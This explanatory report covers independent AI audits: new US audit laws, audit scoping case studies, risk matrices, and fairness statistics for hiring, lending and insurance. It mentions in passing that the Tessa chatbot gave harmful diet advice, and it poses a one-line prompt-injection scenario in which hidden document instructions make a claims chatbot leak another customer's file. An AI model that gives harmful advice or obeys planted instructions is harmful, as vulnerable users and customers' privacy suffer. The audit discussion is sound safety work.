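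California passed the first law of this kind, SB 813, in September 2026. According to Senator McNerney's office, it takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary system, run by the state's Government Operations Agency, with rules on the expertise that verification organisations need. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813. It creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Neither law requires developers to hire an outside reviewer. Virginia's General Assembly passed a law directing a legislative commission to study whether the state should license verification organisations, and to report by November 2026.

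In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the head of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that large developers would need two audits a year and that verification organisations would be shielded from liability. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

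Obernolte introduced a narrower bill based on that draft on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers, both determined by figures from the previous three years. A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. The auditor would also have a right of access to staff and systems, which the Illinois law does not spell out. Because the thresholds include spending, the bill could cover a start-up with very high computing costs but too little revenue to fall under the Illinois law.

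Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations were adequate. The bill defines "adequate" as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation would report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not edit the findings before officials saw them. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had reported the weakness and the company had ignored an adequate recommendation. That rule gives reviewers a good reason to report their doubts, perhaps even trivial ones.

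The proposals differ on what should happen after a bad result. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three of them. The June draft would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene. Anthropic's proposal would let government block or deter the deployment of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI's would give government only an advisory role.

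None of the federal proposals is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that it is unclear what they will do about AI and that states may move faster. If Congress passes an audit requirement at least as strict as Illinois's and equivalent rules on incident reports, the Illinois law allows the state to accept compliance with the federal rules instead.

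### The case for and against a mandate

O'Neil's experience is one of the better arguments for requiring audits. If companies with faults they can't repair tend to decline audits, a voluntary system will mostly examine other companies. NTIA concluded that required independent evaluations, where the risk warrants them, provide a check on false claims and encourage better testing. One company told the agency that firms have few incentives to commission outside audits unless the law or their clients require them. Another submission argued that the market, if it has any effect, probably rewards lax auditors. That would be a reason to regulate auditors as well as require audits, since a company forced to buy an audit may look for a lenient auditor.

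Like BSA, other business groups objected to NTIA about missing standards and the cost to small firms. A human-resources association added that audits could deepen mistrust of the technology and infringe intellectual property rights. NTIA thought the costs were manageable. It listed suggestions such as shared auditing standards and tools that let an auditor ask specific questions without receiving all of a company's data.

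Cost is a weak objection to laws that cover only companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue or a billion in AI spending. The lack of standards is a more serious problem. Illinois avoids much of it by letting each developer write the framework that the auditor applies, but its audits therefore reveal less about whether the framework is any good. The FRONTIER Act would have reviewers judge that directly. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. There is also no accepted method for weighing a model's benefits against a small chance of catastrophe, if a reviewer had to do so. It seems more workable to require compliance audits now and add judgements of adequacy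 as methods improve, provided that legislators do not treat a passed compliance audit as proof of safety.

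## What does an assessment examine?

The Illinois law specifies what an auditor's report must cover. In a voluntary assessment, the client and the reviewer decide this during scoping. Their biggest choice is whether to review one use case, a product line or a whole organisation.

Suppose a vendor sells its CV-scoring tool to 50 employers. A reviewer who assesses one use case, such as a supermarket chain hiring warehouse staff, can follow real applications from the advertisement to the job offer and find out whether recruiters ever open low-scoring CVs. But the reviewer learns little about the other 49 employers, and people may read the results too broadly, as they did with HireVue's audit of a single test. A reviewer who assesses the whole product can find faults that affect every customer, such as a tendency to misread foreign qualifications, but won't learn what each customer does with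 the scores. A reviewer who assesses the vendor as an organisation examines its rules, its staff and who has the authority to stop a release. This can improve the vendor's future products, but the reviewer might not examine any of the tool's scores.

The two sides also have to agree on the standard for judging the system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) divides audits into ethical, legal and technical ones according to this standard. The vendor's tool could comply with discrimination law and still violate the vendor's own published principles, or rank candidates no better than chance.

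In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues describe how they negotiate scope at the consultancy BABL AI. They first agree with the client which algorithms and datasets to examine, how much of the client's own testing the report can use, and which parts will become public. They then survey the possible harms, and may recommend extra tests if they find a new risk. The client can turn down a test, but once it has agreed to the revised list of tests, nobody may change it, which makes it harder to drop a test because the results look bad.

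### A narrow scope in practice

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches jobseekers with employers. An employer submits a vacancy, and an analyst at the agency turns it into search terms. TalentClue, a commercial platform, returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist from them. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of this process by Eticas, an algorithm auditing organisation. The audit used about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

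Galdón-Clavell found gaps between women and men by examining the stages of the process and types of job separately. Comparing only the beginning and end would not have revealed them, because women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. For full-time jobs, 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men reached the shortlist, an adverse impact ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, the rates were almost equal. In 15 of 20 sectors, women's profiles went to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than men's did. People aged 55 or over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, did not appear in the data. The service may have failed to reach them or screened them out, or someone may have removed their records before the audit.

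The period under review also mattered. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and less than 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor with only one year of data could have formed a very different impression depending on the year.

The cause of the gaps was harder to establish. Analysts kept no record of their search terms. TalentClue let them filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditor how its software matched and ranked people. The gaps could therefore have come from the pool of candidates, the software or the analysts' choices.

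The funding terms also limited the audit to bias. Before the main work, the auditors checked the system against a list of twelve kinds of risk and identified privacy and governance as possible problems. They did not assess either, and the paper makes this clear.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

In January 2026, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a framework meant to cover a system from the first idea to everyday use. The reviewer first finds someone to speak for each of six roles: leaders, who set the organisation's goals and policies; designers, who turn a business need into a technical problem; developers, who prepare the data and train the model; deployers, who test the system in its setting and install it; end users; and affected communities.

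The reviewer interviews the people in every role, though one person may fill several, about the stages of the system's life. The first stage is the value proposition, where the organisation decides what problem it wants to solve and whether AI would improve on the current approach. The second is problem formulation, which turns that need into something a model can predict. The later stages are data collection, data processing, statistical modelling, testing and validation, deployment, and monitoring. Questions depend on the role. For example, the reviewer asks a leader which alternatives to AI the organisation considered, a developer how the team dealt with missing data, and an end user how the output affects a decision.

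The reviewer also collects artefacts, meaning the data, code, models and documents that the work produced. The final step is to grade the system with a maturity matrix, a table that describes four levels of practice for each of 41 topics. Every topic gets one grade for process, based mainly on the interviews, and another for outcome, based on the artefacts. The topic of organisational feasibility, for example, concerns whether the system suits the way people already work:

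| Level | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | The team never considered how staff do the task today or where the system would fit | The old way of working is better in every relevant respect |
| Basic | The team looked at how staff do the task, but still needs approval for the changes involved | The system fits some existing practices, but the disruption makes it a poor match overall |
| Intermediate | The team has approval, but could have consulted more people or records | The system fits most existing practices and suits the organisation despite major changes |
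| Industry-leading | The team has fully considered the fit and has approval | The system fits existing practices and the business model |

Separate grades are useful because careful work can still produce a bad system. One team might consult everyone, get approval and deliver a tool that slows the staff down, while another might consult nobody and, by luck, deliver one that works well. A single grade would hide this difference, and the two teams need different advice.

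The reviewer then gives the system one of four overall verdicts:

1. The reviewer did not have enough access to judge it.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of the industry's baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The verdict depends on the system's weakest topic. If the reviewer cannot grade a topic because they lack access, the system gets the first verdict. Otherwise, it gets the second if its lowest grade is "lagging", the third if its lowest is "basic", and the fourth only if every grade is "intermediate" or better.

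This prevents a vendor from making up for a serious weakness with excellent work elsewhere. However, the framework gives all topics equal weight, so failing to document decisions about data counts as much as having no way to switch off a harmful model. A buyer can't tell from the overall verdict which of these went wrong, so they should also read the grades for each topic, which the report template includes. The baseline is also less official than it sounds, because Kim and colleagues drew it from earlier research and their own experience of building AI systems.

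### What the two pilots found

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. Interviews lasted one to two hours.

The first system attached standard tags to business documents at a private firm. The firm had already retired the tool, which never got beyond testing. The team interviewed four employees, who together covered every role except end users and affected communities. The interviews showed that leaders had pushed for the tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. Nobody had adequately consulted the staff it was supposed to help, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Kim and colleagues argue that a review at the value proposition stage would have made the failure less costly.

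The second system was meant to improve how a public agency allocated housing resources, and the agency was still testing it. This time the researchers interviewed seven people, including three end users. Three successive development teams had worked on the system, so some knowledge of the early decisions was lost. One end user wanted to know how the model would affect people downstream but had no way to find out. This user also struggled with some of the questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all. The researchers did not interview anyone from that group, so the pilot did not test whether they would.

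The team also showed the framework to two outside experts, a data scientist and a director, both from large financial services companies. Both thought it covered the right people and stages and that professionals could learn it easily. The data scientist said the definitions of designers and deployers might be too broad in some settings. The director pointed out that real projects often return to earlier stages or blend them, and that somebody would need to keep the framework up to date. Their approval is weak evidence because they had seen only a short presentation and had not used the framework.

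The pilots' main limitation is that the researchers collected no data, models, performance records or documentation from either organisation. They tested the interviews, which supply the process grades, but hardly any of the other half of the method. If they had applied their grading rules strictly, both systems would have received the first verdict, inadequate access. The team also used interviews from the first pilot to help write the matrix, so that pilot was only partly a test of it. The pilots are good evidence that a few hours of interviews can expose a badly conceived project, but they don't show that the framework can tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

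### Reviewing a whole organisation

The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca published five principles for the ethical use of data and AI in November 2020. Among other things, they require its systems to be fair, secure and explainable. At the end of 2021, it hired an outside firm to check how far the company had put them into practice. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. The paper discloses that AstraZeneca was funding Mökander's doctorate.

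The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and then looked closely at selected projects. They interviewed decision-makers and read samples of documentation, but did not examine code, datasets or model outputs. The lack of technical testing surprised some staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The work took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours.

AstraZeneca found it difficult to decide what counted as AI. Its internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians thought a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. The company settled on a list of examples. Its rules covered an automated test that sorts patients into groups for a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data. The list helped managers judge their own projects,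 but it did not give the company a full inventory of its AI systems. The auditors therefore relied on the business to choose which projects they would review in depth, which meant that a department could put forward its best work.

The study found several problems that a test of the models would probably have missed. Parts of the company had not heard of the document that explained how to apply the principles, even during the audit. Research staff tended to think about risks to patients, and commercial staff about financial or contractual risks, so "high risk" could mean different things in different departments. When the auditors asked about the data behind one system, a participant admitted that an outside partner held it and had not shared it.

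*Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance (2024)* was written partly by AstraZeneca staff who had helped set up the company's AI governance. It reports that the review gave the company valuable feedback. But the auditors could not establish whether any particular system treated patients fairly. Mökander and Floridi conclude that this kind of audit can verify claims about how a company manages quality, but not claims about the effects of its systems over time.

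### Process evidence and outcome evidence

The auditors in Barcelona had detailed records of who reached the shortlist but almost none of how analysts chose them. At AstraZeneca, the auditors learned how people made decisions, but not what happened to anyone as a result.

Gomez and colleagues describe a similar division at frontier AI companies. Auditors can review the safeguards around a model to find out whether the company would notice and contain an attempt to make the model ignore its restrictions, but they have to test the model to learn how often such attempts succeed. A review of governance can establish who is accountable for a launch decision, but not whether the company's filters and monitoring work. Even well-designed oversight may fail under commercial pressure.

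The right balance between process and outcome evidence depends partly on timing. Before launch there are few real outcomes to study, so interviews and documents matter more. Once a system is in use, a reviewer should put outcomes first, because even a carefully designed system can wrongly reject people. Process evidence is then most useful for explaining a bad result and deciding what to change.

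### The usual subjects, and those that reviewers leave out

Most assessments draw their questions from a fairly stable list of subjects. Suppose an insurer uses a chatbot, built on another company's language model, to advise customers about claims. A reviewer might ask:

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Validity | How often does the chatbot's advice match what the policy really covers? |
| Fairness | Do customers who write in imperfect English get worse advice about the same claim? |
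| Privacy | What does the insurer keep from each conversation, and who can read it? |
| Security | Could someone hide instructions in an uploaded document that make the chatbot release another customer's file? |
| Misuse | Could a customer use it to work out how to word a false claim? |
| Human oversight | Who can switch it off, and what would make them do so? |
| Supplier components | What happens if the supplier changes the model or withdraws it? |

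*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* describes how Belo, a financial technology start-up in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form.

Reviewers don't cover these subjects equally. Of the 58 publications the same paper reviewed, 69% assessed technical performance and about 45% assessed bias, but only 7% assessed oversight, meaning whether people have clear authority over the system's decisions and use it. About a quarter involved outside suppliers. Nearly two-thirds of the publications proposed a method rather than applying an existing one, so the figures reflect what researchers think about more than what working auditors do. Ordinary audits may well be narrower, because the review deliberately chose work with a broad view. The review also cites a survey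 by Rismani and colleagues, which found that more than 57% of measures for evaluating responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

In Hasan and colleagues' experience, companies often first seek an outside assessment because they are worried about bias, and many people treat a bias test as if it covered all of responsible AI. A client who asks for a bias test may therefore get only that, even if a leak of medical records is the greater danger.

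The Carnegie Mellon matrix is broad, but none of its 41 topics is devoted to security or misuse. It covers data breaches under legal and ethical compliance, and misuse under general risks and harms. That may be enough for a document-tagging tool, but not for a system that attackers have a reason to target. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends different assessments for models in training, models adapted for a particular use, the infrastructure they run on, and agents, which can act through other software. If the insurer's chatbot could also pay claims, for instance, a reviewer would need to test whether someone could trick it into sending money. The agenda also advises assessors to admit that nobody yet knows how to measure some aspects of AI security.

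Supplier components are hard to review because the client often has no right to inspect them. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to software purchasing, so that a company can ask for evidence before it signs a contract. They also warn against holding purchased systems to a lower standard than those built in-house, since a company could then avoid its own rules by outsourcing its riskiest projects.

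## How does a reviewer find risks and measure them?

A standard list of subjects, such as privacy and security, helps a reviewer see where to look, but somebody still has to work out who a particular system could harm, and how. Hasan and colleagues gather possible harms from academic research, news reports and conversations with customers, developers and support staff. They make their list as broad as they can before ranking the harms, so that nobody dismisses a serious one too early. The reviewer then has to find out how often the worst harms happen, which usually means turning each concern into something they can measure.

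### The Ethical Matrix

ORCAA, the consultancy that audited HireVue, organises this work with a table called the Ethical Matrix, which it adapted from a method by the bioethicist Ben Mepham. ORCAA describes the table in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*. A reviewer builds it as follows:

1. Settle the use case.
2. List the stakeholders, with one row for each group. The company that built the system gets a row, as do the people it affects. A group splits into two rows if its members have different concerns, as lighter- and darker-skinned people may have about facial recognition.
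3. Ask representatives of each group, in ordinary language, how the system could fail them and how it could benefit them.
4. Make each concern a column.
5. Rate each cell by how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly, using existing data where possible.
6. Colour the cells. Red means that the system could gravely harm the group or break a fixed rule, such as a law against discrimination. Yellow means some ethical worry, and green means that the system serves the group's interests without raising any.

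The finished table also shows where interests conflict. Suppose a payments company uses an algorithm to freeze accounts that look fraudulent. Honest customers want fewer mistaken freezes, but the company loses money whenever it misses a fraud. If the algorithm freezes fewer accounts, it makes fewer of these mistakes but misses more fraud, so someone has to decide how many mistaken freezes are acceptable for each fraud prevented.

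ORCAA gives no formula for combining the three parts of a rating. Hasan and colleagues multiply the size of a harm by its likelihood, then do the same for the closest alternative that doesn't use AI. For example, a self-driving car might hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, which would make that risk a lower priority. The risk would still be a serious concern if the remaining accidents fell more heavily on people of colour.

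### A worked example: the chatbot Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, ran a helpline that nearly 70,000 people used in 2022. In 2023 it closed the helpline and planned to replace it with Tessa, a chatbot built by X2AI. NEDA took Tessa down in May 2023 after screenshots on Instagram showed it giving harmful diet advice, such as keeping to a "safe daily calorie deficit".

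ORCAA later sketched an Ethical Matrix for Tessa. The table below follows its description, with a short reason in each cell.

| Stakeholder | Harmful advice | Loss of trust in NEDA | Accurate advice | Lower costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with an eating disorder | **Red:** could deepen the disorder or cause a relapse | Yellow: may have to look elsewhere for help | Green | |
| Other visitors | Yellow: may follow bad advice | Yellow: may have to look elsewhere for help | Green | |
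| NEDA | Yellow: wants to help its users | **Red:** could fail in its core mission | Green | Green |
| X2AI | Yellow: its product has failed | Yellow: could lose a customer | Green | |
| Psychologists and other practitioners | Yellow: patients could get worse | Yellow: could lose a useful resource | Green | |

The first cell is red because the harm could be severe even if it were rare. If Tessa had attracted as many users as the helpline and had given harmful diet advice to one in every 1,000, about 70 people a year would have received it, and some could have become dangerously ill. A chatbot that gave bad tax advice to as many people might cost them some money, which would probably rate yellow.

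Comparing the system with an alternative is harder. Tessa might look dangerous beside trained helpline staff, but NEDA said the helpline could not cope with rising demand and more callers in crisis. A reviewer would have to decide whether to compare Tessa with the old helpline, a better-funded one or no service at all.

ORCAA made its matrix as a thought experiment after the failure, and a real one would have required interviews with each group. The article argues that an audit using these methods could have avoided the failure, but the right concerns are much easier to identify once the failure is public. Still, a clinician who treats eating disorders would probably have raised the risk of diet advice within minutes. The example can't show whether NEDA would have tested for it thoroughly enough, or delayed the launch if the tests had gone badly.

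### From a concern to a measurement

O'Neil (2023), in *Auditing as Policy*, recommends stating for each concern that it would be a problem if a certain group had a worse result on a certain outcome. The reviewer then chooses what to measure. Her example is a hiring tool that scores applicants from 1 to 100 and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers, from which managers choose people to interview. To look for bias against women, a reviewer could compare women and men by average score, the share placed in each tier, or the share invited to interview.

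It makes sense to track all three measures because they can disagree. Suppose every woman scores 60, while half the men score 30 and half score 90. The averages are equal, but only men reach the high tier. The interview figures are closer to what applicants care about, but they depend on both the tool's scores and the managers' choices, so a gap there would not show which was responsible.

None of them shows whether the tool rejects people who would have done the job well. To find that out, the reviewer needs independent evidence of who was qualified, which is hard to get because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

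O'Neil compares the chosen measures to dials in an aircraft cockpit. Each measure needs a redline, a value at which someone has to act, and the client should keep monitoring the measures after launch.

The data can be as much of a problem as the choice of measure. According to Hasan and colleagues, test data should resemble the conditions in which people use the system, include enough people from each group that matters, and record how those people describe their own race and gender. Many companies don't collect these self-descriptions, so reviewers often infer race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. A later version, BIFSG, adds first names.

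Errors in these estimates can hide a disparity. If a tool passes 75% of one racial group and 55% of another equally large group, and the method assigns one in five people from each group to the other, the measured pass rates would be 71% and 59%. A 20-point gap would look like a 12-point gap. This example assumes the errors are random, but people whose names or addresses are unusual for their group are more likely to be misclassified. If they also tend to be richer or poorer than others in their group, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

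### The adverse impact ratio and the z-test

The most common measure of bias in hiring is the adverse impact ratio, which is the lowest group pass rate divided by the highest. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb, and being above or below 0.8 does not by itself determine whether an employer has broken the law.

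The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so a reviewer also needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. A z-test compares the gap with the amount of random variation to expect in groups of that size. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *p* the pass rate for everyone together, then

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

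If the tool treated both groups alike, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. A result outside that range has a p-value below 0.05, and researchers conventionally call it statistically significant.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 75% of the men and 70% of the women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93. The overall pass rate is 72.5%, so the denominator of *z* is about 0.045 and *z* is 0.05/0.045, or about 1.1. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. If the tool passes only 55% of the women, the ratio falls to 0.73 and *z* rises to about 4.2. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

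The table adds two cases in which the measures disagree.

| Applicants of each sex | Men passed | Women passed | Ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75% | 70% | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 75% | 55% | 0.73 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 75% | 55% | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 75% | 74% | 0.99 | 2.3 |

With 20 applicants of each sex, the ratio is well below four-fifths but the result is not statistically significant. The tool may still be biased, because the sample is too small to reveal even a fairly large bias. With 20,000 of each, a gap of one percentage point is statistically significant but may not matter much. A reviewer who tests many groups also has to expect false alarms, because twenty separate comparisons would produce about one significant result even if the tool treated everyone alike.

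The ratio can also mislead when nearly everyone passes. If an insurer accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, which looks acceptable, but the second group is rejected five times as often. Reviewers should also look at rejection rates when rejections are rare and serious.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The law firm Ogletree reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines from January 2027. However, Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers could still face claims over the unequal effects of their hiring methods without the guidelines. New York City's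 audits would still have to include the ratio under the city's own rules.

### What lenders do without an official test

American lenders have tested their models for discrimination for much longer than most employers. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders do this. Lenders usually begin by rating each model's risk, and most thoroughly test the models that directly affect customers, such as those that approve loans or set prices. They check whether any input is a protected characteristic or closely correlated with one. Some keep red, yellow and green lists of inputs that are banned, doubtful or acceptable.

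For the riskiest models, they then compare outcomes between groups. Some use adverse impact ratios. Others use standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores. Still others use marginal effects, which estimate how much belonging to a group changes a person's chance of approval. Thresholds vary because no regulator has set a method. One engineer told the researchers that any reasonable approach would do, and another wanted the regulator to supply a number.

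Guidance made a difference where it existed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a paper on using BISG to estimate race, and the method became standard in the industry. But one engineer said lenders mostly tested for race and sex and had little interest in other protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Since the interviews, the Bureau has removed liability for unequal effects from its main rule on credit discrimination, which may give lenders less reason to test at all.

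One lawyer described a lender that used a more lenient test. The lender compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the historical gap between groups. This test can show that the predictions match past experience. But if earlier unfair loans caused some of those defaults, the lender would be using the results of past discrimination to justify new disparities.

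### Allowing for legitimate differences

A difference in pass rates can have a legitimate explanation, and ORCAA uses a method called Explainable Fairness to look for one. The reviewer chooses a protected group and an outcome, measures the difference, and asks whether a legitimate factor might account for it. If so, the reviewer adjusts for that factor and measures again. Any large difference that remains is a problem. *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel, 2024) describes the method for legal readers.

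Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and 150 of the men but only 50 of the women have experience. The tool passes 80% of applicants with experience and 40% of those without, whatever their sex.

| | Men passed | Women passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 120 of 150 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Not experienced | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Everyone | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71 |

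The overall ratio is well below four-fifths and *z* is about 4.1, but men and women with the same experience have the same chance of passing.

With several factors, dividing applicants into groups soon leaves too few people in each. Reviewers use regression instead, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. In slides on car insurance, ORCAA (2022) gives an equation of this kind:

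outcome = *c* + *β*₁ × race + *β*₂ × value of car + *β*₃ × credit score + error

Here *β*₁ is the difference between racial groups that remains after allowing for the car's value and the driver's credit score. In its slides, ORCAA considers the matter settled if *β*₁ is very small or not statistically significant. The second condition is too lenient for a small insurer, which may have too few customers for even a large difference to be statistically significant.

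The equal pass rates within each row of the table don't show that experience is a legitimate factor, or that the tool was right to give experienced applicants double the chance of passing. Experience might be essential for driving a forklift but almost irrelevant to packing boxes. And if the employer used to hire only men for the work, allowing for experience would also excuse the effects of its own past discrimination.

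### Who decides what counts as legitimate?

ORCAA says this is a question of ethics and policy, which the statistician should pass to the right people. Its article gives the example of FICO scores, the credit scores that most American mortgage lenders use. Lenders can argue that the scores measure exactly what they need to know. But mortgage payments have long counted towards the scores, while rent began to count only in 2014, and only in some versions. This favours homeowners, and past racial discrimination in lending helped determine who owns a home.

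Controlling for a factor can hide the problem that a reviewer is looking for. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs as a substitute for their medical needs. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A reviewer who accepted predicted cost as a legitimate factor, and compared only patients with the same predicted cost, would have found no disparity in who got help. Using a closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

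Colorado tried to settle the question for insurance by regulation. A 2021 law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), prohibits unfair discrimination by insurers, including through algorithms and outside data such as credit scores and shopping habits. The state's Division of Insurance began with life insurance and with race, and ORCAA helped it. In September 2023 it released a draft testing rule, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. Insurers that used outside data would have had to:

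1. estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity with BIFSG;
2. use regression to compare approval rates for Hispanic, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants, allowing if they wished for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use;
3. investigate further if a difference was statistically significant and amounted to at least five percentage points;
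4. find out which pieces of outside data contributed to the difference, and correct the problem.

A similar test applied to prices, with further investigation if a significant difference came to at least 5% of the average premium.

Suppose an insurer accepts 90% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants. If controlling for the five permitted factors shrinks the gap from ten points to four, the testing ends, but if the gap is still six points, the insurer has to investigate. The choice of factors can therefore determine whether an investigation is required.

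The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) asked how the Division had chosen its factors and why it had left out health history, which seems an obvious influence on life insurance prices. Including health history would let insurers explain more of any racial gap. But if unequal medical care made some applicants ill, adjusting for health history would also excuse that inequality, much as using predicted cost did in the hospital algorithm.

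The actuaries also criticised the draft's fourth step, which had insurers build one regression without race and another with it, then compare the weight of each piece of outside data in the two. Any difference counted as unfair discrimination. Adding a variable to a regression often changes the weights of the others, so an insurer that followed the rule literally might have had to correct trivial changes. This was a serious flaw, though setting a minimum size for the change could have fixed much of it.

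The life insurers' trade association presented its own version in June 2024, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed that version's flexibility about how to estimate race, but warned that Colorado might not have enough life insurance applications to produce significant results.

The Colorado Division of Insurance has not adopted either version. Its *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) took effect on 15 October 2025 and covers life, car and health insurers. It requires board oversight, an inventory of outside data and models, and a complaints process. Insurers must also correct unfair racial discrimination they detect through the Division's tests, but those tests don't exist yet. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) notes that the Division dropped a proposed requirement for insurers to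 document how they had evaluated outside data for bias.

In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* excused life insurers from describing their tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but said the Division would expect descriptions in later reports. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the Division reissued the bulletin in June 2026 and extended the exemption until it adopts testing rules. Five years after the law passed, Colorado still had no official list of legitimate factors.

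Without such a list, the client and the reviewer have to choose which factors to accept, and the client has an incentive to accept as many as possible. The fairest solution is probably to publish the result with and without each disputed factor. In the hiring example, readers would see a ratio of 0.71 for everyone and 1.00 after allowing for experience, and could judge for themselves whether experience should count.

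### Benchmarks for language models

A chatbot produces text rather than a yes-or-no decision like a hiring tool's, so the reviewer first has to decide which answers count as failures. One approach is to score the model's responses on a benchmark, a set of questions or tasks with the desired answers.

General benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but a good score on multiple-choice questions about economics would reveal very little about Tessa. ORCAA suggests that NEDA could have written its own questions and correct answers about eating disorders, updated them regularly, and tested the chatbot on them. New York City's chatbot for businesses told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The same kind of test, with a few dozen questions that city law clearly answers, might have exposed the problem before launch.

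Scoring free text is difficult. Some automatic methods count the words and phrases a response shares with the desired answer. "Aim for a daily calorie deficit" and "Avoid a daily calorie deficit" share most of their words, but only the first is dangerous advice for someone with anorexia. For a red cell in the matrix, someone who understands the subject should read at least a sample of the responses.

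Benchmarks also become less reliable as they become better known. If the questions and answers were in the model's training data, the model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Reviewers call this contamination. A developer can also tune a model to a well-known benchmark, which can raise the score without improving the product. A reviewer can check for both problems by writing new questions of similar difficulty. If the model gets 95% of the published questions right but only 75% of the new ones, the published score is probably too high. The new questions have to stay private, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the reviewer's work.

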